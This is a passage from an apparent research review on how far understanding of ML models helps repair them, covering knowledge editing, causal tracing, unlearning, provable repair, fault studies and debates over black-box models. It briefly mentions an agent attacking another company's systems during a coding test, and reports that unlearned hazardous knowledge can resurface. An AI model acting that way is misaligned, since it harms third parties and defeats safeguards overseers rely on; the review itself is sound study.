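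This leakage also makes an edit useful. A user may ask who Grete Stern married or who her spouse was, and the two wordings can produce slightly different keys. An edit made with the first wording reaches the second only if their keys overlap. Ideally, the edit's key would overlap strongly with the keys for every way of asking about the fact and with no others, but the model's existing keys may not allow this.

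ROME reduces the leakage by accounting for the keys the layer commonly receives. If C is a matrix summarising those keys, the share of the change that reaches q becomes (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calculated this share for pairs of facts in several families of language models. It was usually close to zero but seldom exactly zero, and the overlap appeared in every layer the researchers examined. Facts overlapped less in larger models. The researchers attribute the overlap to superposition, since a layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 keys without overlap.

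Small leaks can add up over many edits. Suppose each of 1,000 edits makes a change of size 1 and leaks 1% of it into the same unrelated fact. If all the leaks push in the same direction, they total 10, ten times the size of a deliberate edit. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and total about 0.3. Hu and colleagues argue that the interference accumulates until the model fails, but how soon this happens depends on how much of it cancels, which cannot be predicted from the formula alone.

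The same small change can also matter more in some directions than in others. A shift of 0.1 is 1% of activity that is normally about 10, but ten times activity that is normally about 0.01. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that language models have many directions with very weak normal activity, and that the largest relative changes after editing were concentrated there. They do not assume that these directions carry important information, so this part of their work explains how an edit could do damage but does not show that it must.

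### Edits in realistic use

Model editing worked much less well under realistic conditions than published tests had suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct language models' wrong answers to questions, then tested the models as people would use them. In a first trial on one Llama model, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% in earlier tests.

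Much of the difference came from how those tests scored an answer. They used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding words before checking each new one. For example, if the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the correct answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. A model that would have begun with "Marie" is still given "Wilhelm" before producing the second word, so its mistake cannot lead to others. The tests also cut the answer off at the correct length. Without that cutoff, one edited model repeated Röntgen's name over and over. In one comparison on Llama 3, ROME's success rate fell from 95% to 48% when the cutoff was removed.

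When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate fell to 9.3%. One method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5% but badly damaged unrelated answers, and the other five averaged about 3%. A method called GRACE, which keeps its changes in a separate module, left unrelated answers intact but corrected only about 2% of the errors. When the researchers used MEMIT to add facts in batches, later batches also damaged the facts from earlier ones.

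An edit can also fail to change the facts that follow from it. If an edit changes whom Grete Stern married, the model should also answer "Grete Stern" when asked whom the new spouse married. But the reversed question starts from a different name, and so probably from a different key, which the edit may barely affect. Ren and colleagues included reversed facts, aliases and causal relationships in their comparison. In every condition they tested, a simple system that looked up the new facts and put them in the prompt did better than all the methods that edited the model's parameters.

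A model can pass the standard editing tests and still get worse in a way they don't measure. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, then asked it about other facts while showing it passages that agreed or disagreed with what it remembered. After edits with a gentle form of LoRA fine-tuning, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was unchanged at 62.75%, but the model was worse at judging when to believe a passage. When Anand showed it a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one together, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. After the same number of edits with MEMIT, it fell to 45.4%.

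Random changes of the same size did almost none of this damage, so changing the weights by that amount was not enough to cause it. Anand also could not trace the damage to one layer. MEMIT had changed five layers, and applying any one of those changes alone had almost no effect on how the model weighed the passages. A developer who checked each layer separately would have missed the damage. Fine-tuning did harm the model in another way, however, roughly tripling its perplexity on ordinary text.

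In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, 1,000 edits reduced the MMLU score to the level of guessing, even though the tests of edit success still gave a perfect score.

Newer methods may allow more edits before the model degrades. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that models edited with two rival methods fell to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 edits, while its own method preserved almost all of the model's original ability after 500. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. *EngramEdit*, for example, puts new facts in a separate memory that the model uses when relevant. This design resembles the lookup system that did best in Ren and colleagues' comparison, and it limits entanglement by keeping the repair apart from the rest of the model.

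### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Locate-then-edit assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

The researchers located each fact with causal tracing. In one example, a model completed "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original activity in a few layers at a time, leaving the noise in place. The more the probability recovered, the more information about the fact those layers carried.

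If the assumption were right, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing results. The researchers used ROME to edit each fact at several layers and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, stronger tracing results went with slightly less successful edits.

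ROME worked so well at every layer except the last that tracing had little variation left to explain. Success varied more when the researchers tried other editing methods and other goals, such as strengthening or erasing a fact, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as the tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a fact over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute, even if that layer is far from where the information is stored. Tracing shows which layers carry the information, but someone editing the model needs to know how later layers will respond to a change.

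The result counts against a simple version of the diagnosis, in which developers could easily repair a model if they knew which part was responsible. Understanding can still help with repair, as causal tracing did when it helped researchers identify MLP layers, and the last word of a subject's name, as good places to edit on average. But more detailed knowledge may still not allow a repair without side effects. Nadaf's method of preventing emergent misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

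Later research has found that the link between where a fact is stored and where it can be edited varies. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used causal tracing on three sentences that connect the Eiffel Tower with Paris. The tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20 respectively, so a developer could not have used it to choose a single layer for that fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing results and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in the other, Dream, because edits kept working in layers where tracing found little. A developer therefore has to try edits at different layers to find out whether tracing is a good guide for a particular model.

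### Removing knowledge

Sometimes developers want to remove information from a model, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon, without replacing it. This is called unlearning, which can have two aims. One is to produce the model that training would have produced without certain data. The other is to make the model unable to provide certain information, whatever data it came from. Deleting one document may achieve the first aim but not the second if other documents contain the same fact.

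The most direct test of the first aim is to retrain the model without the data and compare the two models, but unlearning is meant to avoid that expensive run. For the second aim, testers usually ask the model for the information. A refusal or a wrong answer to one question is weak evidence that the information is gone. In Hase and colleagues' version of erasure, for example, an edit lowers the probability of "Spain" after a sentence about a university in Madrid. If a different question about the university has a key that overlaps only 30% with the edited one, about 70% of the old value may remain.

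A stronger test is to try to recover the deleted information. In 2023, Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used ROME to delete facts from GPT-J, then searched the model's internal layers and tried reworded questions. They recovered the deleted answer 38% of the time.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used a more revealing test in 2024. They tried to make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and asked about the rest. The facts were independent, so the model could not work out the rest from the ones it was retrained on, yet it regained 88% of its original accuracy on the rest. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had mainly stopped the model from using it.

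Removed knowledge can even return by accident. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied how this affects unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. They found that models retained 21% of the knowledge the methods were supposed to remove, and 83% after the weights were rounded to four bits. Such methods tend to change each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5 when rounded to one decimal place.

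Keeping the material out of training works better. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models given safeguards only after initial training. They could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt. Applying this approach to an existing model requires retraining it from the start.

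### Repairs with formal guarantees

Provable repair starts from a list of requirements and looks for the smallest change to the weights that is certain to meet them. Take a model that computes w₁a + w₂b, with weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Its output for (1, 0) is 0.5, but the developer needs at least 1. The output for (1, 1) is 2, and the developer wants it to stay between 1.9 and 2.1. These requirements become

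w₁ ≥ 1 and 1.9 ≤ w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2.1

A standard method called linear programming can find the smallest total change that satisfies the constraints, which gives weights of 1 and 1.1. The outputs for the two listed inputs are then guaranteed, so those inputs need no further testing. But the guarantee doesn't cover inputs that the developer left off the list, such as (0, 1), whose output has fallen from 1.5 to 1.1.

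In a deep network, changing an early weight can switch later neurons on or off, so the requirements are no longer linear inequalities. In 2021, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur avoided this problem by using one copy of the network to decide which neurons are active and another to calculate their values, then changing only the second copy. With the pattern of active neurons fixed, the output is linear in the weights of any single layer, and linear programming works again. For some networks, the method can also repair behaviour on every input in a region, such as all the images between a clear photograph and a foggy version of it. Their largest example was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with roughly a million weights.

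In 2024, Zhe Tao and Thakur extended provable repair to larger image classifiers and to BERT models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The guarantees cover small variations on chosen inputs. These models are still thousands of times smaller than the largest language models. The behaviour required of them is also easy to write as inequalities, while nobody has a comparable formula for when a chatbot is flattering its user.

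## Problems that better understanding would not remove

People disagree about what counts as flattery, and tracing every computation inside a chatbot would not settle that disagreement. Other problems start outside the trained model, with a bug in ordinary code, a dirty camera lens or a failed chip. Records of past faults give some idea of how common these causes are.

### What the fault records count

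Most of the detailed counts are several years old. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 GitHub bug fixes and found 970 bugs. The posts and fixes concerned five deep-learning libraries, including Caffe and Theano, which few developers use today. More than 66% of the bugs in the Stack Overflow posts crashed the program. Bugs arose most often during data preparation (32%), followed by training (27%) and choosing the model (23%).

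Some of the bugs that caused no crash were ordinary mistakes too. One user tried to display a handwritten digit and got a black square, because the code had converted pixel values between 0 and 1 to whole numbers, which turned nearly all of them into 0. Multiplying by 255 first would have fixed it. Another user's network stayed at about 55% accuracy from the second pass through the data to the tenth, until an expert suggested a different optimizer. Weak understanding of trained models explains that case better, since choosing an optimizer is largely trial and error. About 24% of the bugs came from unsuitable model settings or structure, but Islam and colleagues blame these partly on users who did not know enough about deep learning, so some of the understanding those users lacked already existed.

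Ordinary bugs make up an even larger share when researchers don't start from questions about deep learning. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) gathered 37,000 bug reports and code changes from GitHub projects that use deep learning libraries. In a random sample of 100, 97 concerned generic programming bugs, which suggests that the true share was probably between 91% and 99%. They then filtered the GitHub material for words such as "layer" and added popular Stack Overflow questions, but only 149 of the 1,059 items they read described a fault specific to deep learning.

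*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews a similar record of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, a chain of programs that prepares data, trains models and puts them into service. It concludes that most outages had less to do with machine learning than with how the pipeline spreads its work over many computers. Chip Huyen's course notes, *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), report that 60 of the 96 failures (63%) had no direct connection to machine learning. Some were scheduler errors, and others occurred when a program incorrectly joined data from several sources. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) describes 30% of the failures as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. The split therefore depends somewhat on how the reviewer classifies a failure, but machine learning accounts for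 a minority of failures in both versions.

The newer counts mostly cover bugs in the software around language models. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) examines programs that spread a model over many chips. The most common causes of bugs there are misuse of library functions, wrong configuration, incorrect implementation and missing preconditions. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classifies 929 bugs in the programs that run finished models, including a crash when a user loaded a model with compressed weights. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) finds that most bugs in language-model libraries went undetected because the tests were inadequate. These studies looked for bugs in code, so they could not have found faults in a model's weights.

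Hardware failures are another such problem, and Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2025) reports that large jobs are the most vulnerable to them. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a job on one chip would probably finish without a failure, but a job on 10,000 chips would have one about every 4.4 hours.

### Faults in the data

Many of the faults that do involve machine learning start with the data. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building models for uses such as cancer detection and road safety. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes growing trouble later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more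 in a given project. The table gives the share who reported each cause.

| Cause of the cascade | Share of practitioners | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A changing physical environment | 54.7% | Complete model failure, abandoned projects, harm to the people served |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Costly rework, harm to the people served |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Costly rework, a new data source, quitting the project |
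| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Discarded data, wasted time |

The practitioners were recruited from professional networks and developer communities and described their own experience, so the percentages show how many people had encountered a problem, not how many faults it caused.

Better understanding would help with some of these cases. Developers trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when small specks of dust appeared on the images. Someone who knew which features the models relied on might have predicted this. Another team predicted where poachers would strike, but rangers on patrol told them the locations were wrong. Most poaching attacks were missing from the data, and studying the model's weights could not have revealed them.

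A correct model can also become wrong because the world changes. Huyen describes a company that hired consultants to build a model for predicting grocery demand. The model worked well at first, but a year later it was leading the company to order too much of some items and too little of others. Understanding the model could have helped the company see which assumptions no longer held, but it would still have had to collect new data and update the model.

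### What practitioners say is missing

Practitioners rank lack of understanding much higher than the fault counts might suggest. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people who had worked with such systems to pick their top five difficulties from a list. For building models into software, 20 chose the lack of explanations for outputs, 19 chose keeping track of model versions, and 15 chose unrealistic expectations. For models in use, 19 chose silent failures, in which a model gives wrong answers without warning, and 17 chose lack of transparency. The survey was small, and the researchers were also testing their own set of safeguards, which included explanations. This may have influenced which difficulties they put on the list.

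Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, report a similar complaint, that existing tools can show that something is wrong but often not why. They interviewed only four people, all academic researchers, who also named poor input data as one of the most common sources of failure. One had found that a model was bad at recognising names associated with a particular ethnic group, and responded by finding more examples of those names and retraining the model. The title of another interview study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), expresses the same frustration, and its interviewees described keeping models running as highly iterative manual work.

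Developers who fix reported problems spend little of their recorded effort analysing models. Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, studied 100 closed issues (bug reports or change requests) from four open-source projects. They labelled 988 actions and pieces of discussion, of which 41 (4%) were specific to AI. Developers monitored a model's performance in 22 issues, but inspected its architecture to understand its outputs in four. Of the 64 issues that concerned AI components, 28 required changes outside the main code: 17 to software versions or the computing environment, five to prompts, three to data and three to hyperparameters.

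These figures probably understate how much work models need at companies that deploy them. Two of the four projects, TensorFlow and scikit-learn, are libraries for building models, so their developers often have no finished model to investigate. A sample of closed issues may also miss the hardest problems, which can stay open for years.

### Why complaints and counts differ

Counting faults gives each one equal weight, but a few hard ones can take up most of a team's time. Suppose a team spends one hour fixing each of 90 ordinary bugs and 40 hours fixing each of 10 faults in trained models. The model faults make up 10% of the count but take 400 of the 490 hours, or 82%. None of these studies measured hours in a way that would show whether real teams resemble this example.

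The records also miss many silent faults. A crash produces an error message that people can post in a forum, but a model that gradually gets worse may produce no message at all. *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021) says that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often first to notice an incident. In Abdelkader and colleagues' survey, 19 people relied on user feedback to learn that a model was not working properly, and only seven relied on system crashes.

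Humbatova and colleagues saw this difference within their own study, because they also interviewed 20 researchers and developers. Only one problem, a missing step in preparing the training data, was among the five most common both on the websites and in the interviews. Interviewees mentioned a shortage of training data 14 times, but it never came up in the online material. Misuse of a library function came up ten times online and never in the interviews. Humbatova and colleagues note that posting a question online usually cannot solve a training problem.

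But practitioners can also blame opacity for faults with ordinary causes. When a model gets worse and nobody knows why, they may naturally complain of a "lack of explainability", even if the cause is a bug in the software that feeds the model. Huyen warns that many apparent changes in the data are caused by internal errors, such as missing values filled in incorrectly or the wrong version of a model being used. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, says that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, a lack of computing resources or the configuration of the system that runs it.

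An ordinary mistake can still be hard to find because people do not understand the model. One of Humbatova and colleagues' interviewees had loaded data with its channels in the wrong order. The program ran without an error, and the interviewee still did not understand how. In a TensorFlow issue that Adnan and colleagues studied, developers struggled to tell whether a code change had improved a model's accuracy, because repeated runs gave different results. Both would count as problems with code, but they would have been easier to resolve if the developers could have reliably predicted how a correct program should behave. The fault counts therefore provide much less information about why problems take so long to find than about where they start.

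### Requirements that nobody has settled

Developers who understand how a model behaves still have to decide what it should do. Al Alamin and Uddin (2021), in *Quality Assurance Challenges for Machine Learning Software Applications*, list ambiguous requirements among 31 challenges they found in earlier research, and note that insufficient specifications are a problem for ordinary software too. Expected behaviour is harder to define for a trained model because it can change with the data.

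Some requirements conflict even when each is clear. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans for two groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, 50 would. The bank wants the model to treat the groups equally, and it can measure equal treatment in several ways.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who repay | 72 of 80 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
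| Applicants who would repay and get a loan | 72 of 80 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Applicants who would default and get a loan | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The model's results for the groups are equal on the first two measures but very unequal on the third. As long as the groups repay at different rates and the model approves some people who default, no change to the model can make all three measures equal, so people have to decide which one matters most. The same would be true of a simple points system that everyone at the bank understood.

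Unclear requirements therefore limit what the diagnosis can explain, but they do not account for most of the faults described so far. Nobody disputes that a car should not steer into a guardrail, or that an agent should not attack another company's systems during a coding test. People can also agree on a requirement in clear cases but disagree in borderline ones. Understanding what a model currently does can make these disagreements easier to settle. Huyen gives the example of a hiring model that favours applicants from a certain university. Recruiters interview only the people it recommends, so the next version learns from those hires and favours the university even more. Seeing how much weight the model gives each fact about an applicant can reveal this loop, but the company still has to decide which facts the model should use.

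### The alchemy exchange of 2017

Others accept that developers understand little about their models, but deny that this is a good reason to worry. The best-known version of this dispute followed Ali Rahimi's award talk in December 2017 at the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, which had produced real advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, even though alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

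One of Rahimi's examples came from an engineer whose model training had suddenly broken. Another team had changed how part of TensorFlow rounded numbers, and the model's error rate rose from under 25% to about 99.97%. A fault count would probably list this as a software change. Rahimi used it to show how fragile training was and how little anyone could say about why. He asked for more simple experiments and theorems, which could explain the parts of a larger system.

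Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, publicly disagreed, arguing that useful inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before much of aerodynamics. He also thought demanding theory first could do harm. In his view, researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well, because nobody could guarantee that their training would converge.

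Later progress supports LeCun's main point, since language models have become far more capable without a satisfactory theory of how they generalise. Developers can benefit from a technique even if they are wrong about why it works. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal activity during training and often makes training faster and more stable. Its inventors thought it worked by reducing shifts in each layer's inputs, an explanation Rahimi criticised in his talk. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added such shifts to a network that used the technique, and the network still trained well.

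The history of the steam engine also shows what trial and error cannot do. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out that the efficiency of a heat engine has an upper limit, which in modern terms is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 373 K (100°C) and gives it off at 293 K (20°C) can turn at most about 21% of the heat into work. Engineers could have built better engines for another century without being able to show that none would ever pass that limit. Developers who want to rule out a rare but dangerous behaviour need a similar kind of argument, because more successful trials can only lower the estimate of how often it happens.

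### The defence of black boxes

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, made a more practical case in *In Defense of the Black Box* (*Science*, 2019). She argued that a model nobody can explain is still useful when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one, when the model gives the best results available, or when its answers suggest something for people to investigate. As an example of the last case, a network trained on photographs of retinas could classify them as coming from men or women. Nobody had noticed such a difference before, so the result gave researchers a new question to study.

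The argument about costs is easy to put into numbers. If a model is right with probability p, a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, using it pays on average when

pG > (1 − p)L

Suppose the probability p of a right answer is 0.6 and a right answer is worth £100. If a wrong answer costs £10, each use gains £56 on average. If a wrong answer costs £1,000, each use loses £340 on average. Wrong answers were expensive for the oil company in the Peltarion study because they could lead it to drill useless holes.

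This calculation requires a value of p that holds in use, but not an explanation of the model. Tests can supply such a value for many things that people do not fully understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although researchers still debate exactly how they work. A trial of an anaesthetic remains useful because the next dose contains the same molecule and human bodies change very slowly.

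Tests of steel samples apply to new beams for similar reasons. An engineer can pull samples apart until they break, and the next beam made to the same recipe will be nearly as strong. A beam that holds ten tonnes in a given position will also hold five, so the engineer can allow a margin, for instance by never loading the beam with more than half of what broke the samples. A language model may solve a hard problem and fail an easier one, so testers can't create a similar margin by testing it on problems harder than those it will face in use.

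New releases weaken the comparison further. A company may replace its model several times a year, and each new version is more like a new drug than another dose of the old one. As Sheng and Lu's counts of negative flips showed, even a better version can fail where the old one succeeded. Underwood suggests in *SRE for ML* that a team that keeps retraining the same model can predict its reliability from the average of its earlier runs. If 19 of the last 20 versions worked, the next has about a 95% chance of working. For a new kind of model, the team would have to find a comparable one and adjust for the differences, which Underwood calls harder and leaves to future work. A theory of which differences matter would help with that step.

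Developers can avoid some of this trouble by keeping one version in service and testing it thoroughly. Holm's argument is therefore stronger for a fixed model with a narrow job, such as sorting microscope images, than for a general assistant, which people keep finding new uses for even if its weights never change.

### Studying models from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise a different objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They do not dispute that understanding AI systems would be good, but they think much of the field is using the wrong approach. A complex system's behaviour comes from a huge number of interacting parts, so an explanation that starts with the parts may be too long for anyone to grasp, or may leave out too much to be useful. They also point to years of disappointing results from this approach.

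Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns in the whole system, as psychologists do when they study behaviour without following every neuron. For AI, they favour representation engineering, in which researchers measure or change a pattern of activity that represents a concept such as honesty. These patterns are much like the trait directions used to screen training data.

This argument is about which kind of understanding to look for. The diagnosis that weak understanding underlies many problems does not depend on starting with neurons. Nadaf prevented emergent misalignment in a Qwen model by blocking a few persona directions. That fix used a high-level description of the model, and it still supports the claim that a problem can shrink when people understand its cause. Repairs that needed no knowledge of the model's internals, such as adding better data, are stronger evidence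 against the diagnosis.

Knowing the parts can still matter when a high-level pattern stops holding. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, without tracking individual molecules. At high pressures its predictions become inaccurate, because molecules take up space and attract one another. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals used those two facts to correct the law. Similarly, if someone monitors a model through an honesty direction and it stops correlating with honesty after an update, they may have to look at smaller parts of the network to find out why.
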